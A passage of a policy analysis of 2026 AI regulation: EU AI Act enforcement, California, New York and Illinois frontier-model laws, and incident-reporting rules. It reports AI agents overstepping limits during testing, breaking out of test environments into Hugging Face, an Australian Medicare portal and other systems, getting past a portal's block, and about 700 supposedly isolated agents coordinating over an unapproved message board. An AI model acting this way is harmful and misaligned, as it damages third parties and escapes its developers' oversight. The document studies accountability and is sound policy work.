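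A signatory that breaks the Code does not automatically break the law. If it skips an outside evaluation, for example, the Commission would have to show that the company's testing also fell short of Article 55. That should be easier when the company chose to meet that article by following the Code. A promise under the Code is therefore firmer than one under the White House accord, though both are voluntary.

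The complaint about burden has some substance, since CSET considers the chapter's minimum standard far beyond current industry practice. But CSET regards this as an improvement, and the heaviest duties fall on companies that can afford enormous training runs. The Code's vagueness is harder to defend. It requires each developer to decide who oversees systemic risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors its management, and who provides assurance that the arrangements work. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains how to interpret this commitment and the related ones on resources and risk culture, and provides a checklist. But it was published in October 2026, more than a year after the Code, so a developer that had tried to comply from the beginning would have had to guess what the commitment required.

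### Powers and fines

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents and other information from developers. If what they provide is insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself, require corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Other companies that build products on a model can complain about its developer, and the AI Office has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers.

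A developer risks a fine if it intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules, ignores an information request, gives misleading answers, refuses to take a required measure or denies the Commission access to a model. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of the developer's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

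The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its turnover last year or €15 million, whichever is higher. It could fine a developer with a turnover of €20 billion up to €600 million. For a start-up with a turnover of €100 million, 3 per cent is only €3 million, so the maximum is €15 million, or 15 per cent of its turnover. The €15 million maximum applies to any company with a turnover below €500 million.

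Basing the maximum fine on the previous year's turnover favours fast-growing companies. If the large developer's turnover has since tripled to €60 billion, the maximum fine is only 1 per cent of its current turnover. Losing the European market would probably hurt such a company far more. But a market restriction also offers limited protection against hacking, because criminals outside the EU could keep using the model to attack networks inside it.

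### The first information requests

The AI Office first used its powers in late August, when it requested information from developers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, writes that developers with systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55.

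Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One asked about security, independent evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the AI Office. Arab48 instead links the figure of 30 to safety and security, and says the recipients included Chinese companies. Mondaq's account is more detailed and seems more reliable about which companies received which request. The Commission has not published the recipients' names.

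The AI Office titled its letters "Simple request for information", which makes it slightly unclear how binding they were. According to Mondaq, for AI systems, as opposed to the models inside them, a company may ignore a "simple" request and risks a fine only if it gives a false answer. For general-purpose models, however, a company can be fined for ignoring a request. A developer that relied on the title and did not reply would therefore be taking a considerable risk.

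On 14 October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed in a speech in Dublin that enforcement had begun. The same day, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents had hacked outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) said that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that Euronews had reported that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Constantin's outlet had not independently verified the Euronews report. The security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

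Officials said both companies had told the Commission about the incidents before announcing them, according to a Reuters report relayed by Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. The officials had not yet decided whether to follow up formally. If Euronews is right about the later requests, they show what a statute adds to voluntary cooperation, because the AI Office could insist on better answers.

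In October the Commission was still reviewing the replies to its information requests. Such a request is not a finding that a company broke the law, and the Commission appears not to have fined a developer or restricted a model under these powers by early December.

### Whether the AI Office can check the answers

Before August 2026 the Commission had few formal powers over these models. *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission would rely on the Scientific Panel's alerts for the first year. But when that year was almost over, the Commission was still describing the panel's first meeting as recent, so the panel can't have provided much supervision by then.

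The AI Office had more than 140 employees in the first half of 2026, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. More than 40 worked in its AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that the Commission was adding 38 people as enforcement began. They have to supervise companies from start-ups to OpenAI and DeepSeek, and also work on deepfakes and labelling.

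That may be enough people to read model reports and ask good questions. Testing hacking skills independently is much harder, and AISI needed five months to build one of its test ranges. Executive Vice-President Virkkunen said in July that the EU would expand its capacity to evaluate models, especially on cybersecurity, and aimed to have this working by 2027 (*Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*). The AI Office can demand access to a model, but until then it will probably depend on outside experts, other governments or the developer's own results to judge how well the model hacks.

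### Models that developers keep out of Europe

The Act regulates only models that developers place on the EU market, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains. When Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026, it was therefore unclear whether the Act covered the model. That probably depended on whether any partner received it in Europe. Even if the Act did apply, the Commission could not yet have forced Anthropic to give it access to the model, because its enforcement powers would not begin for another four months.

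The Commission had to negotiate for access to models instead. In May, OpenAI offered European institutions and companies access to its cyber tools. By then the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic without discussing access to a model, according to iTnews' *EU says OpenAI offers to open access to cyber security model*. Anthropic later offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos. Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that from August developers would have to comply with requests for information and, where necessary, for access to models.

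The Commission wants strict control of models with strong hacking skills, but it also wants European defenders to be able to use them. These aims can conflict because a developer that finds the duties too heavy can leave Europe out of a release, and European defenders would then have to do without the model. Virkkunen's July plan includes a blueprint for "structured access", meant to help developers and European organisations agree on who gets a model and on what terms. It also includes a secure platform for trying out AI in cyber defence, due by the end of 2026. Neither measure obliges a developer to offer its model in Europe.

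### Tests inside the developer's own walls

The hacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents happened during testing, which lawyers have argued is covered by the Act's research exemption. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping "before they are placed on the market". On a plain reading, a company could lose control of a new model in its laboratory without breaking any of the Act's rules for general-purpose models.

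The Commission has several replies. Article 55 expressly mentions risks from a model's development. Virkkunen has argued that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, and the Code's frameworks are supposed to include models still in development. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) also cites a recital (an explanatory passage in the Act's preamble) about models that a developer builds into its own systems. The Act does not cover some of these models if the developer uses them only internally, but it does cover those with systemic risk.

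These arguments are fairly strong for a model already on sale in Europe, because the exemption covers only the time before release. If the developer runs a new test on such a model and the model breaks into somebody's network, the duty to reduce systemic risks plausibly applies. The arguments are much weaker for an unreleased model that engineers in California are still testing. The recital deals with models inside systems that a company offers or puts into service, and an experiment may not count as such a system. A general reference to development also cannot easily override an explicit exemption.

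A narrow reading of the Act would leave a serious gap, since a model that can escape its test environment can do damage before anyone sells it. But legislators may have accepted some risk to keep regulators out of ordinary research. OpenAI and Anthropic could avoid a ruling by answering the AI Office's questions in full. The next developer would then face the same uncertainty.

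## What US state laws require of developers

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a statute on frontier models. These laws expressly cover a developer's internal use of its own models, whereas the EU's AI Act is unclear about unreleased models. The state laws also depend much more than the Act does on the developer's own promises. Each requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework, so a company that breaks its framework can also break the law.

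California acted first. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 and signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 repeat most of SB 53's definitions almost word for word.

### Which developers are covered

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. The cluster of 20,000 chips that would pass the EU threshold in about two weeks would need nearly five months to pass this one. Fine-tuning counts towards the total, so a model can pass the threshold after its original training. The law applies once a company starts a training run that it intends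 to take past the threshold, so a company can be covered before it has a model to release.

Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", defined as those whose revenues, including their affiliates' revenues, were above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must still publish basic facts about it, report serious incidents and avoid misleading the public about catastrophic risk. But the main penalty clauses in all three statutes apply only to large developers, so a smaller company could not be fined under those clauses for ignoring these duties.

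Only a handful of models exceed the threshold today, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, but analysts expect about 30 to do so by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The law firm adds that the laws cover any model that people in the three states can use, wherever its developer is based. They could therefore cover a large Chinese developer of open-weight models, but a penalty could be hard to collect if the company had no American assets.

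### When hacking counts as a catastrophic risk

All three laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; escaping the control of its developer or user; or carrying out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

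The definition therefore covers helping a person make a weapon of mass destruction, but not helping a person hack. Suppose a criminal asks a model for an exploit, checks each step of the attack himself and shuts down a chain of hospitals, doing $2 billion of damage. The damage is large enough, but a human supervised the attack, so on a plain reading it falls outside the definition unless the model also escaped somebody's control. The same attack would probably count if he gave the model the name of the hospital chain and left it to work alone. An attack like those in AISI's Zero Energy tests, where the models were given only a goal, would also be hard to describe as supervised. The California legislature's findings list "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" among the dangers without this limit, but a court would normally give the definition more weight.

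A developer has to manage the risk of an incident that would meet the $1 billion damage threshold, even if no such incident has happened. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count towards the threshold.

The laws also exclude information that is already public in much the same form, but only if it comes from a source other than a foundation model. Fable 5's answers therefore wouldn't qualify on the basis of Anthropic's argument that rival models could find the same flaws. They might qualify if a textbook or public database of exploits contained much the same information.

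### What the developer must publish

A large developer's framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides a model is dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside testers, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. The company must review the framework every year.

The company must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model, summarising its risk assessments, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as this report. The company may redact trade secrets and details whose disclosure would endanger security, but it must explain the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the full version for five years. It must also send the state summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months, and report serious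 incidents within 15 days in California or 72 hours in the other two states.

The laws differ more in how they are run:

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025; amended 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 2028 |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
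| Registration | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Yearly outside audit | None | None | Required |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Who can sue for it | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

The New York dates come from *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the Illinois dates come from Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026).

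New York's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it handles the ten subjects, while California requires it to describe only how it "approaches" them. New York's new office can also make rules, including extra reporting requirements, and large developers pay its running costs. A company that operates a frontier model in the state without registering risks a further penalty of $1,000 a day, a small sum for a business of this size.

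### How a promise becomes a duty

The legislature that passed SB 53 found that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough. Rather than write its own safety standards, it required each large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, and made failure to comply with that framework a violation that carries a penalty.

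A hypothetical developer has revenues of $2 billion. In its framework, it promises that before it releases any model able to attack a company network on its own, an outside team will test the safeguards for ten working days, and that it will fix any universal jailbreak the team finds. After a competitor announces a launch, the developer cuts the test to four days and releases its model without fixing a known jailbreak. It states in the system card that it followed the framework.

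In 2025 the company would have faced some embarrassment if anyone found out it had broken its promise. Since January 2026 California's attorney general has also been able to sue. The state would have to prove that the company is a large frontier developer, that its framework contained the promise and that the company broke it, but not that anyone used the jailbreak or that the model was especially dangerous. The false statement in the system card is a separate violation, so the company could owe up to $2 million.

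The safest way for the company to avoid this is to promise less. If its framework said only that it "considers outside testing where appropriate", a four-day test, or no test at all, would not violate it. According to the California State Assembly's committee analysis, the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. A careful lawyer would probably advise a company to remove every number and deadline from its framework. The law may therefore make frameworks more reliable but less ambitious.

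The company could also amend its framework, but SB 53 requires it to publish any materially changed version, with a justification, within 30 days of the change. On one reading, the company could drop the ten-day rule on 1 March, release the model on 2 March and tell the public on 31 March. A court might not accept this, because the law also requires the company to comply with its published framework, which would still contain the ten-day rule on 2 March. An amendment made after the release would come too late to excuse the breach.

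A third possible defense matters particularly for hacking. The law defines a framework as a set of protocols for managing catastrophic risks, and most human-directed hacking isn't a catastrophic risk under the statute. A developer that broke a promise to block requests for ransomware could argue that the promise was never legally part of its framework, even if it appeared in the same document. The attorney general would presumably reply that a company can't publish a document as its framework and later say that parts of it don't count.

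If a developer weakens its framework, anyone can compare the old version with the new one, and a materially misleading justification for the change could violate the law. Customers and journalists may also notice when a company removes a safeguard just before a launch. Companies faced that pressure before SB 53, but the law makes such changes harder to hide.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

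OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) describes it as the first launch the company treated as "High" in cyber capability. Fortune (2026) reported on 10 February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking the law.

The complaint is about safeguards against the model itself going rogue, for example by deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. OpenAI's framework calls for these in addition to classifiers that stop users from hacking, which are not the subject of the complaint. The Midas Project argued that a "High" cyber rating made the safeguards against going rogue necessary, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before the release.

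OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards are needed only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to pursue a goal over a long period without help. OpenAI conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the intent in the safety report it published with the model.

The two sides therefore agree on the cyber rating but disagree about what OpenAI had promised. If the Midas Project is right about the wording, OpenAI's best defence would be to show that it had the safeguards in place. If OpenAI is right, the question is whether the model had long-range autonomy, which OpenAI assesses itself. OpenAI rated the model below "High" for AI self-improvement in the system card, but a model can work alone for a long time without being able to improve AI systems.

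OpenAI's clarification is weak evidence of what the framework meant beforehand, because the company published it with the release it was defending. If the clarification changed the framework, SB 53 would have required OpenAI to publish the modified version and a justification within 30 days, but this requirement would not apply if it only explained the existing text.

Good faith might not be a complete defence either. SB 53 has an exception for misleading statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, but the exception does not cover failures to comply with the framework. OpenAI could therefore have broken the law even if it sincerely believed its own interpretation, although the attorney general could consider its sincerity when deciding whether to sue.

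The Midas Project cannot sue for the penalty, and its complaint is only an allegation. Fortune's article appeared five days after the release, so it does not cover any later action by the attorney general. New York and Illinois could not have penalised anyone under their laws by early December 2026, because neither law was yet in force.

The case suggests that vague wording protects a developer almost as well as a weak promise does. It also shows why a state might want someone other than a watchdog limited to published documents to check compliance.

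### Who would notice a breach

Outsiders can see that a developer's framework promises a ten-day test, but they usually can't see how long the test lasted. California relies partly on employees to reveal such details. SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. Developers may not punish them for reporting a violation to the attorney general or federal authorities, and large developers must also give them an anonymous internal reporting channel.

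The Illinois version of this channel requires monthly updates to the employee and quarterly reports to directors. California's SB 53 contains the same requirements in nearly the same words, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois version as going beyond California's approach. The law firm's comparison is better supported for New York, whose act has no whistleblower provisions, and for audits, which only Illinois requires.

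The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must report whether the developer substantially complied with the law, including the developer's duty to follow its own framework. In the invented case, the auditor could ask for the testers' contract and learn that they had only four days.

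The company must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. The version it sends to the state is also redacted. The audit requirement is a stronger check than the White House accord provides, because a company that fails to hire an auditor can be fined. However, the auditor judges only whether the company followed its framework, so a developer with a vague framework could pass every year.

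California passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026. CIO Dive reported that SB 813 sets out how independent verification organisations can assess AI models for compliance with state law, and that AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and transparency. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) dates SB 813 to 9 September. Jerry McNerney, the state senator behind SB 813, called it a first-in-the-nation framework in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

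Illinois had already made audits compulsory two months earlier, so California's rules for auditors are the new part. Those rules could matter outside California. Illinois requires an auditor to have "demonstrated competence" but has no registry of its own, so a developer looking for an acceptable firm might well start with California's registry. SB 53 only requires developers to describe how they use third parties.

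### How much the penalties would hurt

A $1 million penalty is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold. The EU could fine the same company about 3 per cent of its revenue. A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $1 million in less than half an hour, so the penalty alone is unlikely to persuade it to postpone a valuable launch.

The total could be higher because the maximum applies to each violation, but SB 53 doesn't explain how to count them. If a developer broke its framework for five models and falsely claimed compliance each time, the state might count ten violations. Penalties could then reach $10 million in California, or $28 million in New York or Illinois if every violation after the first qualified for the higher maximum. Even then, the lawsuit itself, the internal documents it might reveal and the effect on customers would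 probably be more serious than the penalties.

None of the three states reviews models before release. The states will publish annual reports on serious incidents, with California's due from January 2027, but they will anonymize and aggregate the information, so a hospital choosing a model won't learn from the reports which developer had the incidents.

### If Washington overrides the states

A federal law can displace state law on the same subject, which lawyers call pre-emption. SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law pre-empts it or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. A company could therefore have to follow a classified testing contract even if the contract conflicted with a duty under SB 53.

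There is still no federal statute to replace the state laws, and the June order and the September accord are both voluntary. Congress could write national rules that replace the states', or it could bar state rules without replacing them. In the second case, developers could once again break their safety frameworks, which are central to SB 53, without a state penalty.

The states have planned for a federal system that works alongside their own. California and New York can let a developer satisfy their incident-reporting rules by following an equivalent federal rule. Illinois would accept compliance with a federal standard in place of its whole act, but only if that standard also required independent audits.

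The governors who signed these laws say they would prefer national rules. When he signed SB 315, JB Pritzker of Illinois said that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation" but had been unwilling to, according to the Springfield Business Journal. Newsom made a similar appeal when he signed the two audit bills, according to MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026). Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored SB 315 in the Illinois senate, said the state was not willing to wait.

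A developer can use one framework and one system card for all three laws, so the usual argument for pre-emption, that companies shouldn't have to follow different rules in every state, is fairly weak against these laws as they stand. The argument would become stronger if New York's new office used its rulemaking power heavily, or if other states chose different thresholds.

For now the three states may be setting a national standard by themselves. Capitol News Illinois (2026) reported that they have about 20 per cent of the country's population but, by lawmakers' estimates, roughly 40 per cent of its AI market. Few developers would give up that much business to avoid publishing a framework, especially when they can choose what it contains.

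## Reporting break-ins by a developer's own models

In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google broke into other organisations' computer systems while their developers were testing or training them. A victim may notice an intruder but usually can't tell that it was an AI agent run by a developer, so governments depended on developers to tell them about the break-ins. The EU and three American states have reporting rules, but most of these break-ins would probably have fallen outside the state rules.

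### How four cases came to light

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, from 11 to 13 July during a test of their hacking skills. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report. OpenAI published that report on 26 August, 44 days after the attack ended.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during misconfigured tests, Anadolu Agency reported. The earliest of these tests was in April, so the public learned of it three to four months later.

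Google's Gemini got into the systems of three companies during a cyber test in May, according to bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian news report. Google confirmed the incident in September, after the press had reported it. Anthropic's tests had begun to go wrong a month before the Gemini incident, although the report describes Gemini's as the first known case of a model leaving a test environment and entering real systems.

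In the fourth case, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

| Case | Break-in | First public disclosure | Who disclosed it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 16 July | The victim | 3 days after the attack ended |
| Anthropic's three organisations | From April | 30 July | The developer | 3 to 4 months for the earliest |
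| Google's three companies | May | September | The press | 3 to 5 months |
| Medicare statistics | 18 June | 23 September | The Australian prime minister | 97 days |

Anthropic was the only developer to tell the public before anyone else did. Private warnings to victims or regulators also matter. OpenAI and Anthropic told the European Commission about their incidents before announcing them.

The June break-in at Medicare might never have become public if Hugging Face had not noticed the July attack on its own systems. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI discovered the June break-in during an extensive review of its models' past behaviour, which it began after the July attack.

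### The Medicare statistics portal

The Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the case on 23 November, at a senator's request. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the case from them. It uses Australian time, so it dates the break-in to the early morning of 19 June, when it was still 18 June in the United States.

OpenAI had asked an experimental model to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that the model was for internal training and evaluation and lacked the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. The model first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to the Medicare portal, which researchers use for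 aggregate figures. When the portal blocked some requests, the model got around the block, read public and non-public files, and wrote files to a government server.

OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said no personal information appeared to be involved.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. The company told the government by email on 10 September, another 29 days later. During those 29 days, the flaw in the portal was presumably open to other intruders, and only OpenAI could have warned the portal's owner.

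The email went to an address where the public can report security flaws to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Staff checked that inbox once a day and opened the message about 36 hours after it arrived. On 15 September they confirmed the flaw, informed the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), which is the country's signals-intelligence and cyber agency, and took the portal offline. The prime minister's office heard about it on 19 September, nine days after the email.

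| Stage | Date in Australia | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the portal | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI has recorded the incident | 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September | 83 |
| Services Australia takes the portal offline | 15 September | 88 |
| The prime minister's office is informed | 19 September | 92 |
| Albanese announces the break-in | 24 September | 97 |

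OpenAI's choice of address is partly defensible, because an outside researcher who had found the flaw would have been right to write there. Its message also offered a briefing and supporting evidence. But OpenAI was reporting a break-in by its own agent, and it did so under the heading "security vulnerability". That may help explain why Services Australia initially rated the impact as low and did not alert ministers for several days.

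According to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*, Andrew Charlton, an assistant minister, said a report should be timely, complete and sent to the right place, and that OpenAI's was not. OpenAI may also have missed an easier way to raise the matter, when Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles met Sam Altman about a week before the government was formally told. The meeting is reported in Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a summary compiled from other press reports. If that is right, they met about three weeks after OpenAI had recorded the break-in.

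The government also wanted some control over publicity. On 18 September the security chief of Services Australia wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. Secrecy had a clear security purpose while the portal was online. That purpose was weaker after 15 September, though staff were still searching their logs to check OpenAI's account of events.

Marles later said publicly that the agent's contact with three other Australian sites appeared "entirely normal". That description seems too favourable, because the documents released in November show that the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from one of them, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare's site.

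### The hearing and the Rapid Review

OpenAI published an apology on 29 September, acknowledging that it should have responded better. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, also apologised to a parliamentary inquiry into AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament in October that they would welcome a law requiring them to report break-ins by their agents. Their support makes it harder to argue that such a duty would be an unreasonable burden, at least on the largest developers.

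OpenAI is unlikely to face penalties in Australia. The federal police told the inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. No court has considered whether the agent broke Australian law. Head Topics says it broke no current law, but the evidence for this is weak. In September, before the official review had finished, unnamed government sources considered a breach unlikely.

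The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) led that review. Its partners included the ASD, the Australian AI Safety Institute and Services Australia, which was therefore helping to review its own handling of the email. PM&C's *Terms of Reference*, published on 24 September, covered whether existing laws and information-sharing arrangements were adequate for a cyber incident involving AI, what AI companies should have to report, and how they should cooperate during an incident.

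The government published the Rapid Review's 18 recommendations on 10 November and accepted them all. It has not published the findings, so outsiders can't judge how well the recommendations address what went wrong. Three of them matter most for developers:

- Recommendation 3 asks the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including reports of misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents.
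- Recommendation 4 asks it to explore legal protections that would encourage developers and others to report incidents and near misses promptly.
- Recommendation 8 asks officials to consider criminal penalties for egregious breaches of regulation, a new offence of failing to prevent harm by a model, or both. The new offence would apply to a company that had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm.

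Other recommendations are that the government itself train staff in AI, strengthen basic defences, connect fewer systems to the internet and clarify how agencies must pass on incident reports. Agencies responsible for national crisis plans are to report by the end of 2026 on how AI might affect the hazards those plans cover.

Albanese told reporters that the recommendations "include mandatory AI company reporting", according to CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website*. But Recommendation 3 is only to "consider" it, and as EconoTimes points out, the review creates no duty and sets no start date. The government did announce the same day that it would legislate, with a bill planned for 2027. Until a law takes effect, an Australian agency whose website is breached by a developer's model will still depend on the developer to report it voluntarily.

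OpenAI has adopted its own deadlines for disclosing incidents. In September an Australian official cited press reports that OpenAI would publish incidents "ready for disclosure" within six business days, and those needing a minor investigation within twelve. These deadlines are fairly short, but OpenAI decides when an incident is ready and how much investigation it needs.

### The reporting deadlines

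The EU's Code of Practice sets deadlines for the serious-incident reports that the AI Act requires. Of the three state laws, only California's is already in force.

| Rule | What starts the clock | Deadline for the first report | Recipient | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | The developer learns that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | No routine publication |
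| California, SB 53 | The developer discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | Anonymised yearly summary |
| New York, RAISE Act | The developer learns of a critical safety incident | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Anonymised yearly summary |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The developer learns of a critical safety incident | 72 hours | Emergency management agency and attorney general | Anonymised yearly summary |

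Deadlines are shorter for more urgent incidents. The Code requires a report within two days if a model seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, and California requires one within 24 hours if an incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The Code also requires developers to update the AI Office at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and to send a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

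Which incidents count matters more than the reporting deadline, although New York's deadline looks much stricter than the EU's or California's. California's SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident: tampering with or stealing a model's weights, if this leads to death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control over a model, if this causes death or injury; and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois follow the same approach.

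A break-in by a developer's own model is on that list only if it fits one of the four descriptions. The EU Code comes much closer to covering such break-ins, because it names serious cybersecurity breaches.

### Which break-ins developers would have had to report

SB 53 probably didn't require OpenAI to report the Medicare case. Nobody was hurt, the damage was far below the $1 billion that counts as catastrophic, and the agent got around the Australian government's controls, not OpenAI's. The New York and Illinois laws probably wouldn't have required a report either, had they been in force. The same reasoning seems to apply to the break-ins by Anthropic's and Google's models, unless the models also deceived their developers.

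It is less clear whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack to California. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged messages on a board that OpenAI had not approved, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. One could describe this as deceiving OpenAI to escape its controls. OpenAI could reply that getting past a technical barrier isn't deception, or that the episode did not raise the risk of a catastrophe. If the attack did have to be reported, the deadline was 4 August, 15 days after OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers. A 72-hour deadline would have expired on 23 July.

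Under the EU Code, OpenAI would have had until 25 July to report the Hugging Face attack. The deadline for reporting the Medicare incident would have been 17 August if OpenAI first learned of it on 12 August. However, the AI Act's research exemption may cover an experimental model that OpenAI never released, and OpenAI could argue that a break-in in Australia posed no systemic risk to the EU. The Code also leaves room to dispute whether reading a statistics site's internal files is a "serious" breach.

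The Commission would have a stronger argument in Anthropic's case in one respect, because one of the models involved, Opus 4.7, was a commercial product. The exemption would be hard to invoke if the break-in happened after that model's release. Google's duties already applied in May and would have covered a break-in that month, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until August.

None of the four rules sets a deadline for telling the organisation whose systems the model entered, so a developer might meet every deadline and still leave the victim uninformed. A report to the AI Office on 17 August would have helped Services Australia only if the office had passed it on.

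A deadline that starts when the developer learns of an incident also does nothing about slow detection. If a 72-hour rule had covered the Medicare case, OpenAI would have had to report by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it actually wrote but still 57 days after the break-in. Most of the delay came before OpenAI knew about the break-in, which it found in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". A company that never carried out such a review would never trigger the deadline.

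Reporting rules alone therefore give a slight advantage to companies that don't monitor their agents. The rules need an accompanying duty to monitor, preferably one that requires developers to watch their agents' internet activity in real time.

### Faulty test environments or misbehaving models

People who want developers to report these incidents disagree about what caused them. Thallam (2026) argues in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* that the failures at OpenAI and Anthropic came from faulty test environments, not from models outsmarting the people overseeing them. In his view, years-old cybersecurity standards would have prevented the failures, and Congress could plausibly set up a reporting regime. He adds that his argument holds whether or not Anthropic exaggerated Mythos's abilities.

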